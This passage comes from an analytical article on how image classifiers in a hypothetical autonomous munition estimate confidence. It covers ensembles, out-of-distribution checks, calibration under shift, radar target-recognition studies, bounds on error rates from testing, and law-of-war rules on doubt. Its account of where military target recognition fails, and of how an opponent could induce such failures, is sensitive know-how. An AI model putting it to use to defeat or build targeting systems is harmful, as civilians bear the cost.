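| Rig, networks differ | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Rig, networks agree | 0.97, 0.97, 0.97, 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

The average score is 0.50 for both the blurred launcher and the rig that the networks disagree on, so a munition with a threshold of 0.80 would attack neither. It would attack the rig that the networks agree is a launcher. Such agreement is quite possible because all four were trained on the same pictures and may all have learned to treat a long cylindrical load as a launcher.

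Young demonstrated the problem in a small constructed case where the true epistemic uncertainty was fixed at 0.368 nats (another unit of entropy). As eight networks trained for longer, their disagreement fell from 0.231 to 0.00035. He also showed that in a different kind of training, disagreement depends on the size of the random starting weights, which engineers choose for other reasons. Real ensembles fall between these two cases. Network size may also matter. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) cites findings that estimates of epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks grow.

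Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of answers from a single network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. In the Monte Carlo version, they leave it on, run the same picture through the network many times, and look at how much the answers vary. Using one network saves memory, but each run takes as long as an ordinary classification. The runs also share one set of trained weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

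Distance-based detectors instead use a picture's features, the long list of numbers from which the network's last layer computes the logits. They store the features of the training pictures and measure how far a new picture's features lie from their nearest neighbours. A related method finds the directions in which the training features vary and measures the residual, which is how much of the new picture's features falls outside those directions. If the distance or residual is large, the software treats the object as unfamiliar.

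Rejecting objects that lie far from the training data works only if unfamiliar objects have unusual features. The network learned features that separate launchers from lorries, and it may have discarded whatever distinguishes a rig from both. If so, the rig lies close to the launchers and passes the check. A real launcher under snow may lie far from every training picture, and the munition would then hold fire on a valid target.

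Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures are built into the methods. Uncertainty-based methods treat an uncertain answer as a sign of an unfamiliar object, but the blurred launcher is familiar and gets an uncertain answer, while the rig is unfamiliar and may get a confident one. Feature-based methods mistake distance in feature space for unfamiliarity. The team found that larger models, more training data, estimates of epistemic uncertainty and training on examples of outliers did not fix these problems. Models that learn how likely each picture is, instead of which class it belongs to, had other fundamental limitations.

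### The studies of 2018 and 2019

Two older studies established that these failures are common. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem about networks built from ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

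When all of an input's values are multiplied by a growing factor, the input eventually stays in one region, where the gap between the largest logit and the rest grows in proportion to the factor. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives a confidence of 0.88, a gap of 4 gives 0.98 and a gap of 8 gives 0.9997. For almost any starting input, confidence therefore approaches 1 as the input moves away from the training data. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because it only divides the gap by a fixed number. In radial basis function networks, an older design, the scores instead become nearly equal across the classes far from the training data.

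Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, and the researchers tested those separately. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, and recorded its average confidence on pictures that belonged to none of the ten. As a possible remedy, they added noise images to the training set, searched around each one for variants that the network classified with high confidence, and trained it to score all ten classes equally on those variants.

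| Pictures shown to the network | Ordinary training | Training with noise images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test pictures | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

After ordinary training, the network's average confidence on pure noise was 0.825. The remedy lowered this to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes, and also greatly reduced confidence on images of house numbers. It did not reduce confidence on CIFAR-100, whose images most resemble the training set. A weapon is far more likely to encounter unknown vehicles than noise, so the CIFAR-100 result should concern its makers most.

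In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) measured calibration when familiar objects look different. They distorted the test images of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity, producing 80 distorted versions of each set. They compared the ECE of several methods across those versions. In the table, the upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the versions exceeded.

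| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Accuracy and calibration both got worse as distortion increased, whatever the method. Temperature scaling worked well on mild distortions, but good calibration on ordinary test pictures did not usually mean good calibration on heavily distorted ones. Ensembles performed best under distortion, and five networks gave most of the benefit of ten. However, an ensemble of five needs five times the computing and storage of one network, which is a real drawback on a small aircraft.

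In one experiment from the same study, the team trained networks to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on a mixture that included sixty kinds they had not been trained on. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of 0.9 or above were right. That percentage depends partly on how many unknown bacteria were in the mixture.

### Tests with newer models

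Results on artificial distortions don't always hold for changes that occur naturally. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including mammograms from different scanners and tissue samples prepared with different stains. Ensembles again improved calibration, and so did starting from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a very broad collection of pictures that others can adapt to their own tasks. Combining the two worked best.

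For single networks, the most effective step was to add a few images unrelated to the task, in this case photographs of textures, when fitting a correction such as temperature scaling. Recent methods designed specifically for shift weren't necessarily better than simpler ones.

Improving calibration under shift often worsened calibration on familiar pictures. If a munition's makers adjust its scores for snow, a score of 0.80 may understate the chance that a classification is correct on a clear summer day. With a fixed threshold, the munition would then miss launchers that it could have identified.

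Results were worse on satellite and aerial images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 pretrained networks and one untrained baseline on such images, both clean and under simulated disturbances such as cloud. On the two datasets where every network received ordinary colour images, ECE on clean images was 0.023 for networks pretrained on satellite or aerial imagery and 0.024 for those pretrained on ImageNet. Under cloud at the third level of severity, ECE rose to 0.44 for the satellite and aerial networks and 0.25 for the ImageNet networks. Pretraining on the right kind of imagery had not made the networks' confidence more dependable, and it left them more overconfident under shift than the ImageNet networks.

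At the heaviest level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 15%, yet nearly all the answers still had high enough confidence to pass the rule meant to filter out doubtful ones. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles made up for the damage. A final layer based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the expected calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

The two studies seem to disagree about ensembles, possibly because of how Lehmann and colleagues built their classifiers. They kept each pretrained network fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, so every member of an ensemble worked from the same features. If cloud corrupts those features, all the members receive the same bad information. A weapon maker whose hardware has little memory would be tempted to build an ensemble this way.

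Developers who choose an off-the-shelf satellite-image model will also find little published information about its calibration. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that presented such models, and none reported a measure of calibration.

### Unknown types that resemble known ones

The drilling rig is dangerous because it looks like a launcher. Chen, Xiao and Fang studied this situation with photographs of aircraft in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026). They trained a classifier on 50 types of aircraft and tested it on those and 50 others it had never seen. The software could accept a picture as a known type or reject it as unknown.

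They used three measures:

- The known rejection rate (KRR) is the share of pictures of known types that the software wrongly rejects.
- The false known acceptance rate (FKAR) is the share of pictures of unknown types that it wrongly accepts.
- The high-confidence false known acceptance rate (HC-FKAR) covers only the unknown aircraft that the classifier scores at 0.90 or more, and is the share of those that the software accepts.

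In a weapon, a high KRR would mean missed engagements, and a high FKAR would mean false ones. HC-FKAR covers only the errors that a confidence threshold is least able to stop.

With an ordinary confidence threshold at its usual setting, the software rejected 47.5% of the known aircraft and accepted 31.1% of the unknown ones. Among unknown aircraft with a confidence of at least 0.90, it accepted 86.9%. That rate was only 48.4% with an older network, ResNet50, before the researchers replaced it with the stronger DINOv2. The same change raised the share of known aircraft that the software accepted and named correctly from 10.1% to 49.5%. The stronger network was more confident about both the known types and their look-alikes.

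HC-FKAR is a harsh measure for software that uses a plain confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.90 or lower, the software accepts every unknown with a confidence of 0.90 or more, so the rate is 100% by definition. This does not excuse the munition, because its threshold of 0.80 means it does accept all of these unknowns.

Chen and colleagues propose EGUR-A, a method that checks whether the picture belongs with the class the classifier has picked. For the long vehicle, it would check whether the picture's features are close enough to those of known launchers, whether they are clearly closer to launchers than to any other class, whether the picture's nearest neighbours are mostly launchers, and whether it is nearer to the average launcher than to the average of any rival class. The method uses only the weakest of these results, so a good result on one check can't make up for failing another.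 It then combines that result with the residual. The researchers compared EGUR-A with a raised threshold and with ViM, an earlier method that relies largely on the residual. To make the comparison fair, they set each one to reject the same share of known aircraft.

| Method | Known aircraft rejected (KRR) | Known aircraft accepted and named correctly | Confident unknowns accepted (HC-FKAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
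| Confidence threshold, usual setting | 47.5% | 49.5% | 86.9% |
| Confidence threshold, raised | 69.8% | 29.5% | 32.6% |
| ViM | 69.8% | 27.4% | 9.7% |
| EGUR-A | 69.8% | 27.0% | 7.1% |

Using features helps a great deal. At the same rejection rate, the residual and EGUR-A both accept far fewer confident unknowns than the raised threshold does. EGUR-A has only a small advantage over the residual, and the residual did slightly better across all unknown aircraft, with an FKAR of 7.8% against 8.8%. But both methods rejected seven in ten aircraft of types the software had learned, and a munition that rejected launchers at that rate would be of little use to troops under rocket fire. These were unusually hard cases, since telling aircraft types apart is difficult even without unknowns. EGUR-A accepted almost none of the photographs of textures, which resemble no aircraft.

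EGUR-A shares a limit with any method that works on an already trained network. If the network extracts the same features from an unknown type as from a known one, the software can't tell them apart, however it combines its checks. Only a network that extracts different features, or another sensor, could distinguish them.

### Shift that an opponent causes

Most of these tests use changes that nobody designed to fool the software. In war, an opponent can cause shift deliberately by changing how objects look or what the sensors record. The plastic sheeting around Zaporizhzhia's propane tanks is a simple example from the defenders' side. Another problem in hostile environments is that opponents can infiltrate sensors to make them give bad data, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making*, an account of research for the US Army.

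Snow affects a classifier by accident, but an opponent can try several changes and keep the one that works. The average error across random distortions is therefore a poor guide to the error in combat. Developers would learn more from the worst results, though even those cover only the changes the testers thought of.

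## What tests of military target recognition show

Most of the evidence so far comes from everyday photographs, medical scans and pictures of aircraft. Researchers have also tested classifiers on military ground vehicles for more than 25 years, mainly with radar images.

### Radar images and the two public collections

In synthetic aperture radar (SAR), an aircraft sends out radio pulses as it flies, and a computer combines the echoes from along its path into a sharper picture than any antenna the aircraft could carry would produce alone. SAR works at night and through cloud. But a lorry in a SAR image looks like a cluster of bright points with a shadow behind it, because metal corners and edges reflect radio waves most strongly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a small change in viewing angle can alter which parts of the vehicle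 dominate the picture.

The standard collection is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, collected and released it in the late 1990s, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). Its images have a resolution of 0.3 metres and show each vehicle from all sides. The usual version has ten classes, covering two tanks, four other armoured vehicles, a howitzer (the 2S1), an anti-aircraft gun, a bulldozer and a ZIL-131 lorry. It has no counterpart to the launcher in the invented example, although *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) wrongly lists the 2S1 as a rocket launcher.

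In the standard MSTAR test, a network learns from 3,671 images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below horizontal) of 17° and then classifies 3,203 images taken at 15°. Modern networks get about 99% right, but the test images show the same individual vehicles, in the same configuration, from an angle only two degrees different. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MSTAR scores are close to saturation and may be a poor guide to performance in real conditions.

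SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) followed in 2019. It pairs 1,345 real radar images with simulated ones of the same vehicles from the same angles, again in ten classes. Researchers can train a network on the simulated images and test it on the real ones. This is useful because an army can seldom photograph an enemy's vehicles from every side but can often build computer models of them.

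*IRASNet* (2024) lists earlier methods with accuracies near 95% on this test. But SAMPLE's makers had detailed information about the actual vehicles. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) considers this unlikely in real operations, where vehicles may differ considerably from the computer models. SAMPLE also covers only 70 degrees of the circle around each vehicle and includes no variants of any class. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls aligning each real image with its simulated partner unrealistic, because it requires knowing beforehand which vehicle the image shows.

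### How much of the score comes from the vehicle

A network can score well on MSTAR even when the vehicles are hidden. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blacked out a large square in the centre of every image, leaving only a narrow frame of ground around the edge. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the hidden vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

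The likely reason is that the ground looks so similar in the training and test images. If one kind of tank always stood on the same patch of grass, a network could learn to identify the tank by the grass. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) found that a network that relies on the background loses little accuracy in the standard test, because the background correlates across the training and test sets. Researchers have known about this problem since 2004, and Shaya wanted to see whether newer data and networks had solved it.

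The newer data came from ATRNet-STAR, a Chinese collection of images of 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of terrain. Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on the background alone and on the vehicle alone. To test them on new terrain, Shaya trained the networks on images taken on sandstone and bare soil, then had them classify vehicles at a factory, in a town and in woodland.

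| Image content | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same terrain | ATRNet-STAR, new terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network in the last column classified 96.8% of whole images correctly on the terrain where it had trained, but only 22.8% on new terrain. A network trained only on the vehicles, without background, did eight points better on the new terrain, so the background that had helped the first network was now causing errors.

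Pretraining on radar images didn't solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, relied on the background more than a network pretrained on ordinary photographs did, and got only 16.8% right on new terrain. The collection's makers rank the two networks in the opposite order, so the ranking probably depends on how engineers train them, but both networks did badly in both studies.

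Shaya's study is limited because it used two main networks with one training recipe each, and because blacking out part of an image is itself an artificial change. But accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8% on whole images, so the blacking out can't explain that drop. The invented munition uses a camera and has two main classes instead of 40, so its accuracy might not fall as far. Its makers could still easily run the same check. If their network can identify launchers in pictures with the launchers removed, it has learned something about the places where they took the pictures.

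### New angles and missing pictures

Shaya also tested how accurately the networks classified vehicles imaged from a new depression angle, the downward angle from the radar to the vehicle. The networks trained at one, two or three of four angles (15°, 30°, 45° and 60°), always with 230 images per class, and then classified images from the remaining angles. At the angles they had trained on, their accuracy was between 71% and 89%. At other angles, accuracy depended mainly on the distance to the nearest training angle.

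| Gap to the nearest training angle | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. At a gap of 15°, networks trained at one angle averaged 57.9% and those trained at three averaged 56.3%. More angles with more images at each might help, but Shaya did not test that.

Real training sets usually have gaps for only some vehicles, which proved worse for those vehicles than a gap for all of them. In a further experiment, 30 of the 40 types had training images at both 15° and 60°, while the other ten had them only at 15°. At 60°, the network correctly identified 9.0% of images of the ten types, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. It labelled 89.5% of images of the ten types as one of the other 30. The network seems to have learned to classify any image taken at 60° as one of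 those 30 types.

The consequence for the long vehicle depends on which pictures are missing. If the makers photographed lorries from steep angles but launchers only from shallow ones, a steeply diving munition would tend to classify launchers as lorries and fail to attack them. If the steep pictures of lorries were missing instead, it would tend to classify lorries as launchers and attack them. A tester who checked only the well-photographed types would not notice the problem, since the network still classified 69% of those correctly at 60°.

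Shaya describes these errors as confident misidentifications, but the study reports no confidence scores. Without them, readers cannot tell how many of the errors an engagement threshold would have stopped.

### Calibration on MSTAR

Researchers in this field seldom measure calibration. Zhou and colleagues list the commonly used measures, such as accuracy, false-alarm rate and average precision, and none compares confidence with accuracy.

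Lee and Kim (2025) are an exception. In *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, they trained three networks on MSTAR and measured expected calibration error (ECE) before and after temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted number.

| Network | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Small standard network | 0.011 | 0.021 |
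| All-convolutional network | 0.183 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.034 | 0.034 |

The small network classified 97.9% of the test images correctly and was well calibrated until temperature scaling doubled its expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.021. It had correctly classified every held-back image used to fit the temperature. With no errors to limit the confidence, the fitting procedure kept raising it and settled on a temperature of 0.03, which multiplies every logit by about 32. Nearly every score was then presumably close to 1, since the new ECE almost equals the share of test images that the network got wrong.

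The all-convolutional network is more worrying. It was nearly perfect on the training and held-back images, but got only 76.4% of the test images right and was heavily overconfident. One round of training earlier, it had scored 93.3% on the test images. Its developers could not have seen the drop without labelled images from the new conditions, which they wouldn't have in a real deployment.

Lee and Kim's own correction, which uses features from every layer of the network, reduced the ECE of the first two networks to 0.008 and 0.085. The second figure is still large for a weapon with a threshold of 0.80. It is unclear how big a shift the test involved, because they report training at 15° and testing at 17° and 30°, but their 3,671 training images match the standard set taken at 17°.

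### Flagged as unfamiliar but classified correctly

If a network's confidence is unreliable in new conditions, a munition could hold fire whenever an image looks too unlike the training images. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a check can predict when a network will fail. The researchers were from the US Navy, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the contractor Dynetics.

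The researchers trained 50 copies of one network, ResNet-20, on the same simulated SAMPLE images, with different random starting weights for each copy. They added heavy random noise to the images during training, because networks trained without it classified only 11% to 26% of real images correctly at 17°, compared with 73% to 92% with it. They chose the amount of noise by checking results on those real images, so the accuracies are somewhat inflated.

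To detect unfamiliar images, the team used a distance-based detector of the kind described earlier, which measured how far each image was from its nearest training example. It flagged an image as an outlier if that distance exceeded a limit, which the team set so that about 1% of familiar images would be flagged. On new images made in the same way as the training images, it flagged between 1.3% and 1.6%.

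On 1,345 real images of the same ten vehicle types, the check behaved very differently. The team examined four of the 50 copies closely.

| Copy | Correct, all images | Flagged as outliers | Correct among unflagged | Correct among flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.0% | 30.2% | 76.3% | 52.2% |
| B | 79.9% | 30.3% | 84.7% | 68.6% |
| C | 81.1% | 15.8% | 82.8% | 72.3% |
| D | 87.2% | 32.1% | 91.7% | 77.8% |

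Copy D was the most accurate and had the most images flagged. Copy C was nearly as accurate but had half as many flagged. If a maker had set the limit to flag 1% of images, the weapon would have flagged between 16% and 32% of images of real vehicles, depending on which copy it used.

The mismatch was greater on simulated images without the added noise. The check flagged 90.6% of them for copy D, although copy D classified 93.5% of the whole set correctly. Copy B was right more often on the images the check flagged (91.7%) than on those it did not (83.2%).

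The team also tested 114 real images of two of the vehicle types, taken from a much steeper angle of about 30°. The check flagged between 82% and 96% of these, so it detected the change. But copy A classified only 26.3% of them correctly and copy D 80.7%, although the check flagged more images for copy D. Across all 50 copies, the share of unflagged images had almost no correlation with accuracy at this angle (0.02). On the real images from lower angles, the correlation was 0.36, which would account for only about 13% of the variation in accuracy between copies.

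Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of check is not a good proxy for whether a network can still do its job, but their results show that it has some value for individual images. By the table's figures, if a munition carrying copy D held fire whenever an image was flagged, it would reject 432 of the 1,345 real images. Copy D had classified 96 of those wrongly and 336 correctly. The rule would stop 96 of the 172 errors, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would stop about 55. The error rate among the remaining images would fall from 12.8% to 8.3%.

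The munition would give up 336 correct answers to avoid 96 wrong ones, and it would still give 76 wrong ones. The makers would have to measure this trade-off on real images for the exact network they install, and again whenever they retrain it, because two copies that differ only in their starting weights can behave so differently.

The study included no unfamiliar vehicles that might look like known ones, such as the folded drilling rig, although this is the case that matters most for false engagements. Its only images from outside the ten classes were photographs of small household objects and pure noise, and the check flagged all of them. The study also reports no confidence scores, so readers can't tell whether the check catches errors that would have passed an engagement threshold.

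Shaya suggests a simpler way to decide when to refer an image to an analyst. The sensor's direction is recorded for every image, so software can compare it with the angles of the training pictures for each candidate class and refer the image if the gap is large. A munition out of contact with an analyst could hold fire instead. This check doesn't rely on the network's own features, but it detects only changes in geometry, so a vehicle of an unknown type seen from a familiar angle would pass.

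### Infrared and satellite images

Drones often carry infrared cameras, which record heat. In *Correctness Metric Matters*, Zhang and Su (2026) measured calibration on HIT-UAV, a non-military collection of infrared images taken from drones at 60 to 130 metres. The people in these images take up less than 0.1% of the picture on average. A standard detector had a calibration error between 0.065 and 0.069, depending on how strongly people stood out from the background. A common training method intended to improve calibration raised the error to between 0.068 and 0.076.

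The training method failed because of how it judged whether a detection was correct. Testers usually divide the area where the software's box and the true box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, and count the detection as correct if the result is at least 0.5. If a box of 4 by 12 pixels is off by two pixels sideways and one pixel vertically, the result is only 0.30, though the box is plainly on the person. The training method treated such detections as errors and lowered the software's confidence in them.

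Zhang and Su used a different measure, based on the distance between the boxes. Of the detections that the overlap rule had rejected and that had no other person nearby to confuse the match, it counted 83.8% as correct. Training with this measure reduced the calibration error as they defined it. A calibration figure for a weapon's detector therefore means little unless the tester states what counted as a correct answer. A box two pixels off a launcher may be good enough for a munition, but a box around a lorry mistaken for a launcher is not, however well it is placed.

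Scores can also be too extreme in ordinary pictures. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) describes a network that classified images by whether they contained a vehicle and gave scores too close to 0 and 1.

*Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (Meng, Quan and colleagues, 2026), a civilian mapping study, gives a more favourable result under cloud. It combined optical satellite images with radar to label each pixel by its land cover, and compared the calibration of four networks in clear and cloudy areas. The study's own network, EDC, had an ECE of 0.0065 in clear areas and 0.0053 under cloud. For CloudSeg, an earlier network, the figures were 0.0133 and 0.0120. Meng and colleagues stress that CloudSeg was overconfident under cloud, but its ECE was no worse there than in clear areas. EDC's average accuracy across the land-cover classes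 did fall, from 71% in clear areas to 65% under cloud.

These errors are much smaller than the 0.25 to 0.44 that Lehmann and colleagues found under simulated cloud. The most likely reason is that Meng's networks had trained on cloudy images and also received radar, which cloud barely affects, while Lehmann's had done neither. Cloud was therefore hardly a distribution shift for Meng's networks. The result suggests that a second sensor and the right training images can keep confidence well calibrated in bad weather, though the study didn't test how much each contributed to calibration. The result isn't direct evidence about vehicles, since the radar images had pixels ten metres across and a long lorry would fill about one of them.

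### How much a test can establish

Suppose the munition's makers show it 300 lorries and it doesn't attack any of them. The true rate of false engagements could still be above zero, because a clean run can be luck. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no errors in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

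(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

| Trials without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The 300 lorries therefore show only that the error rate is probably below 1%. To support a claim of 0.1%, the makers need about 3,000 trials without an error. If one error occurs, they need about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim.

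Even a rate of 0.1% might not satisfy a commander, because in the district with 10 launchers among 990 lorries it would mean about one attack on a lorry for every eight on launchers.

The trials must also be independent. MSTAR's 3,203 test images show only fifteen different targets, and Shaya notes that images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates. If the images were independent, a perfect score would put the error rate below 0.1%. In the worst case, where the network gets either all the images of a target right or all of them wrong, the test amounts to fifteen trials, and a perfect score would only put the error rate below 18%.

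The bound also applies only to the conditions tested, so 3,000 error-free trials in summer don't establish a bound for snow. Getting the same assurance for each of four seasons in three regions would take 36,000 trials. The makers could mix all twelve conditions in one test of 3,000, but the bound would then apply to the average over that mix, and the error rate in one condition could be much higher. An enemy who discovered that condition could also make it more common.

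Simulation can supply large numbers of trials cheaply, but the bound then applies only to simulated lorries, and accuracy can be much lower on real images. In Rainey's results, Copy A got 98.4% of the simulated images right and 69.0% of their real counterparts.

### What is not public

None of these studies tested a weapon in service. Armed forces and manufacturers don't usually publish how often their weapons misclassify objects in the field, what engagement thresholds the weapons use or how well calibrated their confidence scores are.

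Deployed systems may well do better than the networks in these studies, because their makers can use larger secret image collections, several sensors at once and narrower target lists. The systems may also do worse, because they have to run on small computers against an enemy who is trying to fool them. There isn't enough evidence in the public results to tell which. Judging from those results, an outside assessor would need to ask for tests on terrain, angles and vehicles that the network hadn't trained on, along with the number of independent trials and the calibration of the answers above the threshold.

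Even an army may not have good figures on how well its munitions recognize targets in the field. A munition destroys its camera and computer when it attacks, so unless it has transmitted its last images, someone has to inspect the wreckage to find out what it hit. If it flies past a real launcher, there may be no record that the launcher was there.

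## What the law of war requires in case of doubt

The crew that launches the munition has legal duties towards anyone in or near the long vehicle, whatever the software's error rate. Most of these duties come from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and mainly governs wars between states. Several of its articles set out what attackers must do when they aren't sure what a target is, but none sets a numerical threshold for certainty.

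### The treaty rules

Article 50(1) requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether that person is one. Article 52(3) covers objects that normally have a civilian purpose, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object to contribute effectively to military action, attackers must presume that it is not being used that way.

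Article 52(3) doesn't clearly cover the long vehicle, because its presumption concerns doubt about how an object is being used. If the crew knew that the vehicle was a civilian lorry but suspected that it was carrying rockets, the presumption would apply and they could not attack it unless they resolved the doubt. In the munition's classification, the doubt is about what kind of object the vehicle is, a lorry or a launcher. A lawyer could still argue that a long vehicle on a farm track is normally civilian and should get the same presumption.

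That gap does not excuse the crew from verifying the target, because Article 57(2)(a)(i) applies to every target. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, such as that given to medical vehicles. Many states have declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A second pass at lower altitude is practicable if the munition has twenty minutes of fuel left and the vehicle is parked, but it may not be if the vehicle is raising its launch tubes.

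Once an attack has begun, Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the attack would probably cause excessive civilian harm in relation to the military advantage. A crew watching live video might see children climb out of the targeted vehicle. If the munition is out of contact, the crew can't see them, and a classifier that only sorts vehicles into launchers, lorries and anything else has no output to indicate that children are present.

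### Who is bound

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and most members of NATO. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not. They must still obey customary international law, the rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it.

The duty to verify targets is part of customary law, as Sari notes, citing the ICRC's 2005 study. The same study lists the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, and treats both duties as applying in civil wars too. A state that hasn't joined the Protocol therefore still can't launch the munition without checking what it will hit.

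The status of the presumptions is less settled. The US Department of Defense's law of war manual used to state that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. A 2023 revision reversed the practical instruction to commanders, who must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

### How much doubt is too much

The Protocol doesn't define "doubt", and governments have filled the gap in different ways. Sari has collected the standards in the table.

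| Where the standard appears | Wording |
|---|---|
| ICRC commentary on the Protocol | "slight doubt" |
| UK manual | "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | more likely than not |
| France and Spain | reasonable certainty |
| United States | good-faith belief |

These standards apply to different decisions, so they aren't points on one scale. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary, even slight doubt obliges attackers to call for more information, but it doesn't follow that slight doubt forbids an attack once they have looked further. The British manual gives the person the benefit of the doubt only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed all the available information. It adds that this rule doesn't override the commander's duty to protect his own troops. The American wording is more about whether the commander reached the belief honestly and on the information at hand than about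 how strong the belief has to be.

Suppose, generously, that 0.87 were a perfectly calibrated probability that the long vehicle is a lawful target. That would easily satisfy the Norwegian wording. But a 13% chance of error is surely more than a slight doubt, so under the ICRC's commentary the crew would need to look again. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the doubt is substantial or the certainty reasonable.

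However, none of these standards, including Norway's, is really a probability. Judges deciding whether an attack was lawful have asked what a reasonable person in the attacker's position would have believed. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used this test in its 2003 *Galić* judgment, on the sniping and shelling of Sarajevo, and tied it to the information the attacker had. A calibrated score instead describes how often a whole group of answers is correct. Two crews could receive the same score of 0.87 for the same vehicle, but if only one crew knew that an aid convoy was due on that track within the hour, what each could reasonably believe would differ.

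The duty to verify requires a crew to do everything feasible to check the target, not to reach a particular level of certainty. A crew that attacked at 0.99 confidence after ignoring a reconnaissance drone already overhead would have breached that duty, even if the vehicle turned out to be a launcher. A crew that had checked everything it could might act lawfully and still hit a lorry.

Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss, in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), argue that the required certainty should depend on the stakes. In their account, a reasonable attacker would accept more doubt about a launcher preparing to fire on a town than about a single soldier walking away from the front, because stopping the launcher matters much more. The attacker would also demand more certainty where a mistake would kill a busload of civilians than where it would destroy an empty shed. A fixed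 level would be too strict in some of these cases and too lax in others.

The idea that a more valuable target requires less certainty describes well how commanders reason, and it explains why states have avoided numbers. The duty to do what is "feasible" to verify a target already lets circumstances affect how much checking is due, but Article 50(1) makes no exception for valuable targets. The Protocol also has a separate rule, proportionality, for weighing military advantage against civilian harm, and it applies only once the target is a military objective. If a target's value also lowers the certainty needed to classify it as a military objective, attackers count that value twice, and they have the most reason to overestimate it.

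A standard that changes with the circumstances is also hard to apply to the hypothetical munition. Its crew set the engagement threshold at 0.80 before launch, when they didn't know whether the vehicle would be firing or parked, or who would be near it. They could have set a stricter threshold near villages, but they could only allow for differences they had thought of beforehand.

### Resemblance and legal status

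The confidence score measures how well the vehicle matches the target profile, but the legality of attacking it depends on whether it is a military objective. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A launcher is military by nature, so looking like one is good evidence for the first condition, but the image usually doesn't contain the evidence needed for the second.

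| What the long vehicle is | Matches the profile? | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| Working launcher | Yes | Yes |
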